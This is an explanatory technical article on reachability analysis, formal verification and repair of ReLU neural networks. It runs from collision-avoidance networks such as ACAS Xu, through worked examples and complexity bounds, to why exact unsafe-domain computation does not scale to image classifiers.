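# Scaling reachability-based verification and repair to image classifiers

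## What do reachability, verification and repair mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on many internal constants, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Testing the network on further examples measures how often it errs, but does not show how it behaves on untested inputs. Verification means trying to prove that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, usually an infinite one. One way to do this is reachability analysis, which computes all the outputs the network can produce from that set. If the network violates the requirement, repair means changing its weights until it complies.

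Researchers have applied reachability analysis, verification and repair to small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture, are far larger, and it is still partly an open question how much of the same guarantee can extend to them.

### A function made of linear pieces

Most of this work concerns one kind of hidden unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). In a ReLU network, all hidden units are ReLUs. For a given input, each unit is either on (z is positive and the output is z) or off (the output is 0). The input's activation pattern is the record of which units are on.

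Once the activation pattern is fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, because units that are on copy their sums and the rest output zero. (Strictly, such a function is affine, but papers on verification use "linear" for both.) The condition that a unit is on is then a linear inequality on the input, so the inputs that share a pattern fill a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces. The network is therefore piecewise linear. A linear region is a maximal convex part of the input space on which the network is a single linear function, and in practice algorithms work with one region per activation pattern.

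*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives an example small enough to follow by hand, a network with one input x, one output y and three hidden units. Only the first unit is on between x = −1 and x = 0, only the second is on between 0 and 1, and both the second and third are on between 1 and 2. These three intervals are the network's linear regions. When x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs x, the third outputs max(0, x − 1), and y is the third minus the second. So y falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at −1.

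### Safety properties and the inputs that violate them

A safety property consists of a set of inputs I and a set of outputs U that no input in I may produce. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues) defines I as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable, and U as a polytope or a union of polytopes.

The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replace a large lookup table. Each network scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, defines ten properties for these networks. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more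 than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Here I is the box of all such encounters, and U is the set of outputs in which that score is above 1,500.

The reachable domain, O, is the set of all outputs that the network produces on I. The network is safe if O and U have no point in common. Since a linear function maps a polytope to a polytope, O is a union of convex reachable sets, one for each linear region that I touches. The unsafe input domain is the part of I whose outputs land in U:

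I_u = { x in I : f(x) is in U }

Definition 3.4 in the 2021 version of the paper by Yang and colleagues wrongly defines the unsafe domain as the inputs whose outputs are *not* in the forbidden part of the reachable domain. It should be the inputs whose outputs are in that part, and the text just before the definition is correct.

In the three-unit network, let I be the interval from 0 to 2 and let U be the forbidden outputs, those of −0.75 or less. Inputs from 0 to 1 yield the reachable set [−1, 0], and inputs from 1 to 2 all yield −1, so O is [−1, 0], which overlaps U. The inputs that produce this overlap are those from 0.75 to 1 in the first region and all those in the second, so the unsafe input domain is [0.75, 2].

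### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns a verdict. It is sound if it returns "holds" only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. According to the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist.

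Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by replacing the reachable domain with an over-approximation, a set that contains the domain and may be larger. The method that takes the least computation is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer. When x is between 0 and 2, the second unit of the small network lies between 0 and 2 and the third between 0 and 1, so y, the third minus the second, must lie between −2 and 1. These bounds are correct but loose, because the calculation treats the two units as independent although both depend on x. If the property forbids only outputs of −1.5 or less, the network is safe, since its true outputs never fall below −1. But the computed interval reaches −2, so a verifier that relies on it cannot confirm the property. If the interval had contained no forbidden outputs, the proof would have been as valid as an exact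 one.

### Whether, where and how much

People use "verification" for three tasks that differ in difficulty. One is to decide whether any input violates a property, and another is to find such an input, called a counterexample. The most demanding is to compute the unsafe input domain, which is the set of all inputs that violate the property. A counterexample proves the network unsafe but doesn't show how much of the input space is unsafe. When Katz and colleagues checked the eighth ACAS Xu property, Reluplex returned one input on which the network's advice differed from the lookup table. This confirmed a fault that simulations had already suggested, but did not show its extent.

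*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the requirement that the output never be negative. An ordinary verifier returns "unsafe", as it would if a single point failed. But on a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 points (87.7%) violate the requirement. Someone choosing between two unsafe networks, or trying to repair one, would want to know this proportion.

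Even the yes/no question is hard in theory, because Katz and colleagues proved it NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running it through the network, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a ReLU network. A single unit can compute the "or" of three true-or-false values, as 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), and a network built from such parts has a violating input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) fills a gap in that proof and shows that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with just one layer and one output. NP-completeness does not prove that the running time must grow exponentially. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the main conjecture about exponential running time was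 refuted in October 2026, although the new algorithm does not cover NP problems in general.

Yang and colleagues also call computing the unsafe domain NP-complete, but they use the term loosely, because the proof they cite covers only the yes/no question. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violations on a grid is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions rather than finding one.

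Outside the worst case, finding one counterexample often takes much less computation than finding all of them. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a verifier that moves from one linear region to the next. On the third and fourth ACAS Xu properties, it identified the violating networks after visiting a single region. On the second property, it needed up to 10,000 regions for most of the violating networks. An exact description of all violations has to account for every region that might contain one.

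The preimage of an output set is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it, so the unsafe input domain is the preimage of U, restricted to I. *PREMAP* (2024) also distinguishes verification, as a yes-or-no question, from the explicit description of a preimage. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, consider the exact preimage intractable for inputs with many dimensions and compute approximations. An over-approximation of the unsafe domain includes every violation but may also include harmless inputs, while an under-approximation lies inside the true domain, so it contains only violations but may miss some.

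### The repair problem

Repair starts from a network with weights θ that violates at least one of a list of safety properties, and seeks new weights θ′ with which the network satisfies them all. A network that satisfies the properties may still be useless. For example, a network that gives "clear of conflict" the same low score on every input satisfies the first ACAS Xu property but would not help a pilot. Yang and colleagues therefore also state a minimal repair problem, in which θ′ must satisfy all the properties while staying as close to θ as possible. Their 2021 version instead set a threshold on the change in the network's performance, such as its accuracy on test data.

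Users care about how a repaired network behaves. Closeness of weights is a convenient measure, but it doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, because a slight change to the weights can alter many outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur require a repaired network to be right on the faulty inputs and on similar ones, and to act as before on dissimilar ones. Ordinary retraining guarantees none of this. It can introduce new faults, and fine-tuning on the faulty inputs alone often makes a network less accurate on what it had learned before.

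Sotoudeh and Thakur change one weight in the three-unit network, the one from x to the third unit, from 1 to 2. The output now turns upwards at x = 0.5 and never drops below −0.5 on the interval from 0 to 2, so the property that forbade −0.75 or less holds. But the change also raises the output at x = 2 from −1 to 1 and alters the outputs for inputs between 0.5 and 0.75, which were never unsafe. A weight of 1.4 also satisfies the property, with a lowest output of about −0.71, and changes less because every input below 0.71 keeps its old output. Repair is awkward to compute because changing a single weight both changes the linear function inside a region and moves the region's border.

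Point-wise repair guarantees correct outputs only on a finite list of inputs. Suppose the engineers know of one counterexample, x = 1.5, and raise the weight to 1.2, just enough to correct it. The output at 1.5 becomes −0.7, which the property allows, but every input from 0.75 to 1.25 is still unsafe. A safety property over a box requires region-wise repair, which guarantees correct outputs at every point of a continuous input set.

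Sotoudeh and Thakur repair one image classifier on individual photographs that it mislabels, and another on all the images along a straight line from a clean handwritten digit to a fogged copy of it. The second repair gives a region-wise guarantee because the line contains infinitely many images, but the line covers only one dimension of a space that has hundreds.

### How much larger images are

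Each ACAS Xu network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in all. An image classifier takes one input for each greyscale pixel and three for each colour pixel. The image sizes below are those of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and the usual format for classifiers of full-size photographs.

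| Network input | Calculation | Number of inputs | Multiple of ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu encounter | 5 sensor values | 5 | 1 |
| MNIST digit | 28 × 28 | 784 | 157 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 614 |
| 224 by 224 colour image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 30,106 |

The networks also get larger. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and constants, while SqueezeNet, the photograph classifier that Sotoudeh and Thakur repair point by point, has 727,626.

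## How does reachability-based repair work on small networks?

Yang and colleagues repair a network in a loop. A program computes every input on which the network violates its safety properties, training adjusts the weights to reduce the violations, and the program then analyses the changed network from scratch. The loop ends when the program finds no unsafe inputs. This final analysis proves that the network is safe, so the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the training. But training may never produce a safe network, and Yang and colleagues capped the loop at 100 rounds in their experiments.

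The paper's two versions share the same analysis but differ in how they train the network. In the 2021 version, Yang and colleagues add corrected examples to the training data and test the method on HorizontalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu. In the 2022 version, they train on the distance between unsafe outputs and the nearest safe ones, and test on ACAS Xu.

### Computing the unsafe inputs

A network with two inputs can illustrate each step. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. The safety property is y ≤ 1.

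The input set is a square, and the program stores its four corners. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. This map is affine, so the program only has to apply it to the corners. The square becomes a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2).

The program then processes the hidden units one at a time. If a unit's sum is positive on the whole set, the set stays as it is. If the sum is negative on the whole set, the program replaces that coordinate with 0. If the sum takes both signs, the program cuts the set in two where the sum is zero and treats each piece by its sign. Here z₁ runs from −2 to 2, so the program cuts the diamond along z₁ = 0, keeps the right half and flattens the left half onto the cutting line. It then does the same to both results along z₂ = 0, which leaves a triangle, two line segments and a single point, one for each of the network's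 four linear regions. In a deeper network, the program would pass all four sets through the next layer and perhaps cut them again.

The output layer adds the two coordinates. The triangle and both segments produce outputs from 0 to 2, and the point produces 0. The program intersects these output sets with the forbidden outputs and finds an overlap in three of the four cases. (It works with closed sets, so it includes the border y = 1.)

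The remaining step, backtracking, finds the inputs responsible. For every set, the program keeps two lists of vertices, one in the input space and one in the current layer, and makes each cut in both. It needs both lists because flattening merges many inputs into one point, so the network can't be run in reverse. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) describes this pairing. A linear map connects each set to its linear region, so every vertex on one list has a partner on the other. In the example, the output rises from 0 at the input (0, 0) to 2 at (1, 1), so it passes 1 at the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5).

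| Units on | Output | Corners of the linear region | Corners of its unsafe part | Unsafe area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, −0.5) | 0.75 |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 0.25 |
| h₂ only | x₁ − x₂ | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5), (1, −1), (0, −1) | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | None | 0 |

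The unsafe input domain has an area of 1.25, about 31% of the square's area of 4. The output reaches its maximum of 2 along the whole edge from (1, −1) to (1, 1).

### Storing a polytope by its vertices

To decide whether to cut a set, the program must check whether a unit's sum changes sign there, which means finding the sum's smallest and largest values on the set. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) names this intersection of polytopes with the units' cutting planes as one of the main difficulties for exact methods. If a program stores a set as a list of inequalities, finding each value requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solvers are fast on a single small problem, but an exact analysis may have to solve two for every hidden unit and every set.

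This is unnecessary if the program has the polytope's vertices. A linear function on a polytope always takes its extreme values at vertices, so the program can evaluate the sum at each vertex and check the signs. To make the cut, the program also has to know which vertices are joined by edges, because the cutting plane creates a new vertex wherever it crosses an edge.

The facet-vertex incidence matrix holds this information. A facet is a face with one dimension fewer than the polytope, such as a side of a square or a square face of a cube. The matrix has a row for each facet and a column for each vertex, with a 1 wherever the facet contains the vertex. For the input square it looks like this:

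| Facet | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ = −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix determines all the other faces of the polytope, including its edges. An affine map moves the vertices but doesn't change the matrix, so the square and the diamond have the same one. Only a cut requires a new matrix. The first cut in the example passes through two vertices of the diamond. The second crosses the edge between those vertices and adds a vertex at (0, 0).

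The earlier face-lattice method records every face of every dimension and which faces contain which. A tetrahedron has 15 faces in this sense, counting its corners, edges, sides and the solid itself. A five-dimensional box, the shape of an ACAS Xu input set, has 243 faces, whereas its incidence matrix has only 10 rows and 32 columns.

### Discarding safe sets early

Repair needs only the unsafe sets, but an exact analysis also computes the safe ones, and in the worst case the number of sets doubles with every hidden unit. In the 2021 version, Yang and colleagues therefore add a filter. Before analyzing a set exactly in each layer, the program computes an over-approximation of the outputs the set can lead to. If the over-approximation contains no forbidden output, the program drops the set without computing the pieces it would have split into. Otherwise, it performs the exact step for that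 layer and applies the filter again to the resulting sets.

The over-approximation avoids cuts by replacing the bent graph of each ReLU with a straight band. Suppose that a unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then

u·z / (u − l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

The two limits are parallel lines. Each vertex of the set becomes two, one on each line, so a set with m vertices has m × 2ⁿ after n such units. Yang and colleagues devised V-zono, a representation that avoids listing them all by storing m central points and n offset vectors. Each vertex is a central point with every offset either added or subtracted. After 20 units, a box with 32 corners takes 52 stored vectors, which represent more than 33 million vertices. Some of these lie inside the set and are redundant, but they don't affect the result.

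The band can be loose, as it is for the two-input network. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ is between z₁/2 and z₁/2 + 1, and h₂ is between z₂/2 and z₂/2 + 1. Adding these bounds puts y between x₁ and x₁ + 2. Over the whole square, this allows outputs from −1 to 3, although the true range is 0 to 2, so the program has to continue with the exact analysis. The band is tighter on a smaller set. For inputs with x₁ between −1 and −0.6, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.47, close to the true maximum of 0.4, and the program could discard the whole strip without cutting it.

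To test a set against one inequality of the forbidden region, the program computes the most dangerous value at each central point by taking every offset in the unsafe direction. If every point in the set violates the same inequality, the set cannot overlap the region. Yang and colleagues also summarise the test as a search for a vertex that satisfies all the inequalities at once. Implementing that search would produce an unsound filter, because a set can pass through the forbidden region without having a vertex inside it.

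The program also works depth-first, following each set to the last layer before starting on the next, so it never has to hold all the sets of a layer in memory. With the filter and this ordering, the analysis of networks that land a simulated rocket ran 3.6 to 6.8 times as fast as the older exact method, 4.7 times on average, and used 64.5% less memory. The gain on HorizontalCAS was negligible, and the slowest network took 61.6 seconds with the filter and 56.8 without it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the computation, which left little time to save through the extra checks.

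### Retraining on the unsafe vertices

The analysis returns the unsafe sets with their vertices, each of which pairs an input x with a forbidden output y. In the 2021 version, the program replaces y with the nearest allowed output, moved slightly past the border, and adds the corrected pair to the training data. It also adds vertices of the safe sets with their existing outputs. Ordinary training then continues on the enlarged data. In the example, the input (1, 1) would be added with a target just below 1 instead of its current output of 2, while (−1, 1) would keep its output of 0. The loop stops once the network is safe and performs above a chosen threshold.

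This requires the original training data, which engineers do not always have. In the 2022 version, Yang and colleagues offer a "non-minimal" repair that does without it. Training minimises a loss, here the total distance from the unsafe vertices to safety:

L_u = sum, over all vertices of all unsafe sets, of the distance from the vertex's output to the nearest allowed output

In the two-input network, the vertices on the border y = 1 add nothing to the loss. The vertices (1, 1) and (1, −1) each belong to two unsafe sets and have an output 1 above the limit, so the loss is 4. If training may change only the two output weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 1, the output at (1, 1) is 2w₁ and the output at (1, −1) is 2w₂. The loss is then 4w₁ + 4w₂ − 4 as long as neither weight is below 0.5. Gradient descent lowers both weights at the same rate until each reaches 0.5. A new analysis then gives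 outputs from 0 to 1, so the network is safe.

No smaller change to the output weights would have been enough, because each of the two corners depends on only one weight. The repair still changes the output on three quarters of the square, although less than a third was unsafe. The example is easier than a real case because changing the output weights leaves the linear regions where they are. Training normally changes the hidden layers too, which shifts the regions, so the computed vertices become outdated. Yang and colleagues train for 200 passes and then recompute the vertices.

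Other methods that train with reachability analysis minimise only the largest distance to safety. Yang and colleagues use all the vertices, which avoids searching for the worst one and gives the training more information about the shape of the unsafe set. They also state that the vertices always include the worst output. This is true when a single inequality defines the forbidden region, as in the example, but not in general. Suppose a property forbids outputs between 1 and 2, and one reachable set runs from 0 to 3. The vertices of the unsafe part are 1 and 2, which both lie on the border of the forbidden region, so the loss is zero even though the set still contains forbidden outputs such as 1.5. Verification would still find the network unsafe, but that set would provide no training signal.

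For minimal repair, Yang and colleagues add a second term, L_c, which measures the error on the training data, and minimise

α·L_u + β·L_c, where α + β = 1

The second term compares outputs, whereas their definition of minimal repair compares weights. The second term can also conflict with the first. In the example, if the data came from the original network, L_c would pull both output weights back towards 1, and too large a β would leave them at unsafe values.

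### Repairing collision-avoidance networks

HorizontalCAS has as many networks as ACAS Xu, with the same numbers of inputs and ReLU units. Its training data are public, so Yang and colleagues could train the networks themselves and use the 2021 method as designed. They wrote three safety properties and found 11 networks that violated at least one. The method repaired all 11, nine of them in under a minute. The slowest repair took 14 rounds and about 18 minutes. Accuracy fell in only one network, by 0.31 percentage points, and rose in the others by up to 2.25 points. It rose perhaps because the repair included further training on the original data.

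The result is better evidence about the algorithm than about aircraft safety. Yang and colleagues modelled the properties on those of ACAS Xu, which gives the advice with the lowest score, and required that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score in certain close encounters. In ACAS Xu, this keeps the system from giving that advice. But HorizontalCAS gives the advice with the highest score, so the requirement as stated only prevents the network from ranking "clear of conflict" last.

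The ACAS Xu experiment in the 2022 version used networks and properties that other researchers had studied. Yang and colleagues counted 35 of the 45 networks as unsafe. Other papers count 36, a difference they attribute to numerical rounding, so even an exact analysis is limited by the precision of the arithmetic. Most of the unsafe networks violate the second property, which says that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score when the intruder is distant and slow. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), which repaired many of the same networks with a different method, counts 34 that violate it.

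The original training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so Yang and colleagues drew 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs at random and labelled them with the unrepaired network's advice. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that network, so it starts at 100%.

They compared their method with ART (abstraction refinement-guided training), which Lin, Zhu and colleagues published in 2020. ART computes an over-approximation of the reachable outputs and trains the network until this larger set contains no forbidden outputs. A variant with refinement computes tighter approximations.

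| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Yang and colleagues, non-minimal | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Yang and colleagues, minimal | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

On average, the non-minimal repair changed the advice on about 13 of the 5,000 test inputs, and ART changed it on about 256. ART's figure does not seem to result from an unfair set-up, because *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports nearly the same mean for it, 94.4%, though with all 36 unsafe networks repaired. The difference between the two exact variants is much less informative, because it is only four or five test inputs and the two were not tuned equally. Yang and colleagues tried six combinations of settings on each network for the minimal repair and kept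 the best, whereas they used a single setting for the non-minimal repair on every network.

Yang and colleagues suspect that over-approximation causes ART's losses in accuracy. If the approximate set contains forbidden outputs that the network never produces, training has to remove violations that do not exist. This explanation fits the better accuracy of ART with refinement. It also fits the course of training, in which ART's accuracy first dropped sharply, sometimes below 20%, and then partly recovered. But the two methods also train differently, and the experiment did not separate the effects of approximation and training.

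Random test inputs seldom fall inside the small boxes that the properties describe, so accuracy on those inputs could stay high even if repair changed the network's outputs greatly inside the boxes. For one network, N21, Yang and colleagues also compared the reachable domains before and after repair. The network violated the second property and satisfied the third and fourth. Their repair removed the unsafe outputs and left the rest of the domain almost unchanged. ART also removed the unsafe outputs, but it altered the whole domain, even on the two properties the network already satisfied.

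The exact method took 65.5 seconds on average for 33 of the networks, slightly less than ART's 71.4. For the other two, N19 and N29, it took 7,173 seconds (about two hours) and 3,635 seconds (about one hour), while ART took 65.6 and 71.5 seconds. All the networks have the same architecture, but the properties for N19 and N29, the seventh and eighth, cover large input domains, and a larger domain usually intersects more linear regions.

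### Repairing a rocket-landing agent

When a control system learns by trial and error, the nearest allowed output is a poor retraining target, since the best action depends on what happens afterwards. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the retraining step and tested it on a simulated rocket landing on a barge. The network takes nine inputs, has 100 ReLU units and controls the main engine's power, its angle and the side thrusters. Two properties require that when the rocket is tilting and turning further over, either the engine angle or the side thrusters counteract the tilt. The network's outputs pass through tanh, which is not piecewise linear, but the program could analyse the ReLU part alone because tanh preserves signs and the properties concern only the signs of the outputs.

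Here the program runs a landing from each unsafe vertex and gives a large penalty for every forbidden action. The agent learns from a mixture of these new runs and its old experience. Yang and colleagues repaired three unsafe agents five times each, and all 15 attempts succeeded, taking two to six rounds and 302 to 2,633 seconds. The average reward rose in 11 attempts and fell in four, by as much as 16.5%, though they call these losses trivial.

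In the 2021 version, Yang and colleagues also report that correcting the rocket agent for one property sometimes made it violate the other, which they had not seen with HorizontalCAS. They attribute this to the two properties requiring opposite actions on neighbouring sets of inputs, so that a correction on one set easily spreads to the other. They had no theory of when the repair loop converges and listed this as an open problem.

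### Veritex

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, presented the method as a software tool called Veritex, without changing the repair algorithm. Veritex combines the incidence matrix, the older face lattice and V-zono, so users can choose between exact and approximate analysis. It reads networks and properties in the standard file formats ONNX and VNNLIB, which lets others apply it to their own networks, and it saves the repaired network in ONNX or PyTorch format. It also extends V-zono to networks with tanh or sigmoid units, for which it can compute only over-approximations.

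According to the instructions for *Veritex* that accompany the 2022 paper, verifying all the benchmark instances takes about two minutes. Repairing 33 of the 35 ACAS Xu networks takes about 40 minutes on a machine with at least 32 gigabytes of memory. Including the other two, N19 and N29, raises the time to about 280 minutes and requires a cloud server comparable to the developers', which had 48 virtual processors and 384 gigabytes of memory. Minimal repair of all 35 takes about 350 minutes. Because training involves some randomness, a second run may produce a slightly different safe network.

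For image classifiers, Veritex has a fast analysis that follows only the hidden units with the most influence on the output. Because this under-approximates the reachable domain, it can reveal a violation but cannot prove that there is none, so it cannot serve as the final step of a repair. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems* (2022), brings the work together and uses reachability analysis to evaluate the robustness of image classifiers. Yang and colleagues had already concluded in 2021 that repairing these classifiers would need new approaches, because computing the unsafe domain of networks with so many inputs remained too hard.

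## Why can the exact unsafe domain not be computed for image classifiers?

Reachability-based repair took about a minute on most of the unsafe ACAS Xu networks, and one to two hours on two whose properties covered large input domains. On image classifiers, the exact analysis takes too much computation because the input set has too many corners to list and the network divides it into too many linear regions. Every round of training also changes those regions, so the analysis has to be repeated. Storing the sets in a different form removes the need to list corners, but all known exact methods still have to deal with the regions.

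### Corners of the input box

Each corner of an input box sets every input to its lower or upper limit, so a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. An ACAS Xu box has five inputs and therefore 32 corners. If only one colour pixel of a photograph may change, three inputs vary and the box has 8 corners. With ten colour pixels, 30 inputs vary and the box has about a billion corners. Storing their coordinates at the usual eight bytes per number takes about 258 gigabytes. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may change, the box has about 6 × 10^924 corners.

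Inputs that stay fixed add no corners, so the number of corners depends on how many values may vary, not on the size of the image. An exact analysis is therefore possible when only one pixel varies.

The exact program uses the corners and edges of each set to test and cut it, and the tables that record them grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. The incidence matrix of a box has 2d rows and 2^d columns. The older face lattice has 3^d faces, because each input of a face can sit at its lower limit, sit at its upper limit or range freely between them. One colour pixel has three inputs and therefore 27 faces, while four pixels have 531,441. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* lists a more concise representation as future work, since the lattice becomes complicated in high dimensions.

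Storing only the vertices, without the edges, does not help much. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) starts from a list of vertices, and one of its algorithms finds the edges by solving a small optimisation problem for every pair of vertices. A one-pixel box has 28 pairs and a four-pixel box has about 8.4 million. The paper tests its algorithms on ACAS Xu. Solver-based repair also grows quickly if it writes a constraint for every vertex of a region.

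Two inequalities per input define the box completely, which comes to only 6,144 for a whole CIFAR-10 image. The problem with corners therefore comes from the storage format.

### Regions from a single layer

The number of linear regions does not depend on how a program stores its sets. Consider a layer of n ReLU units that acts directly on the input. Each unit switches between on and off where its weighted sum plus bias is zero, and those points form a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. The n hyperplanes divide the input space into pieces, which are the linear regions.

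Let R(n, d) be the largest possible number of pieces in d dimensions. Suppose that n − 1 hyperplanes are already in place and one more arrives. It splits every piece that it passes through, and each split adds one piece to the total. The new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, and the others divide it into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) parts. Each part runs through a different existing piece, so

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

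With no hyperplanes there is one piece. The same addition rule generates Pascal's triangle, and it leads to

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. Two units with two inputs give at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions. Three units with two inputs give 7, although three units have eight on-off patterns, because three lines cannot divide a plane into more than seven pieces.

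An ACAS Xu layer has 50 units, and for five inputs the sum is 2,369,936. The sum grows with each added input until d reaches 50, where it equals 2^50. Every on-off pattern can then have its own region, so further inputs cannot add more regions.

| Inputs that may vary | d | Corners of the box | Most regions from one layer of 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grey pixel | 1 | 2 | 51 |
| One colour pixel | 3 | 8 | 20,876 |
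| An ACAS Xu encounter | 5 | 32 | 2,369,936 |
| Three colour pixels | 9 | 512 | 3,160,457,386 |
| A whole MNIST digit | 784 | 1 × 10^236 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| A whole CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 6 × 10^924 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

Layers in image classifiers are much wider than 50 units, though their structure helps a little when few pixels vary. The first layer is usually convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the image, so each unit depends on only one small patch. A layer with 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and a unit for every filter at every position of a CIFAR-10 image, has 32,768 units. One pixel lies in only nine patches, so it affects 288 units, and the bound for varying its three color values is about 4 million regions. If every pixel may vary, the bound has more than 4,400 digits.

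### Depth and max-pooling

Inside each region of the first layer, the sums in the second layer are again linear functions of the input, so the second layer can cut that region with another n hyperplanes. Each hidden layer can therefore multiply the number of regions by up to R(n, d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the bound for a network of ℓ layers, including the output layer, as a constant multiple of n^((ℓ−1)d). Multiplying the single-layer bound across the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network gives a limit of about 1.8 × 10^38 regions.

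The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth, even when the network has a single input. Take an input x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two units that passes on 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5). As x increases, this value rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Adding an identical second layer makes the output rise and fall twice, and each further layer doubles that number. Ten such layers contain 20 units and produce 1,024 linear pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 units produces at most 21.

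Many image classifiers also contain max-pooling layers, which shrink the image by passing on only the largest value in each small block, usually 2 by 2. A pool is linear as long as the same input stays the largest, so it can split a set into four. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) derives a worst case of 4^n sets for n such pools. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang and colleagues) gives 2^(3n), a correct but looser bound because it allows eight outcomes per pool.

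Shrinking one 32 by 32 grid of values to 16 by 16 takes 256 pools, for which the bound is about 10^154 pieces. A set with only three varying inputs can only split into far fewer. Each pool has six borders, one for each pair of its four values, so 256 pools have 1,536. If the pools receive a linear function of the input, the set splits into at most R(1536, 3) pieces, or about 604 million.

### An unsafe domain with too many pieces

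All these numbers are upper bounds on the number of regions, and a filter like the one in the 2021 repair method can skip many of the safe ones. But the unsafe domain itself can have exponentially many pieces. For example, a network with 2d ReLU units can compute the sum of the absolute values of d inputs, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Suppose each input lies between −1 and 1, and outputs above d − 0.5 are unsafe. Since no absolute value exceeds 1, an output can be unsafe only if every input is more than 0.5 away from zero. The unsafe inputs therefore form 2^d separate pieces, one in each corner of the box.

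With 3,072 inputs, the network has 6,144 hidden units and the unsafe domain has about 6 × 10^924 pieces. No program can list them all, and this does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Finding one violation here is easy, and a single formula describes all of them. The obstacle arises only when the answer must be a list of polytopes, which is what exact reachability analysis produces and what its retraining step uses.

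### Star sets and ImageStars

A star set describes a polytope without naming its corners. It consists of a centre c, a list of directions v₁ to v_m called generators, and linear inequalities that limit how far the set extends along them:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, where Cα ≤ b

Tran and colleagues devised the ImageStar, a version of the star set for image classifiers in which the centre and generators are images. A box around a whole CIFAR-10 image needs one centre, 3,072 generators and 6,144 inequalities.

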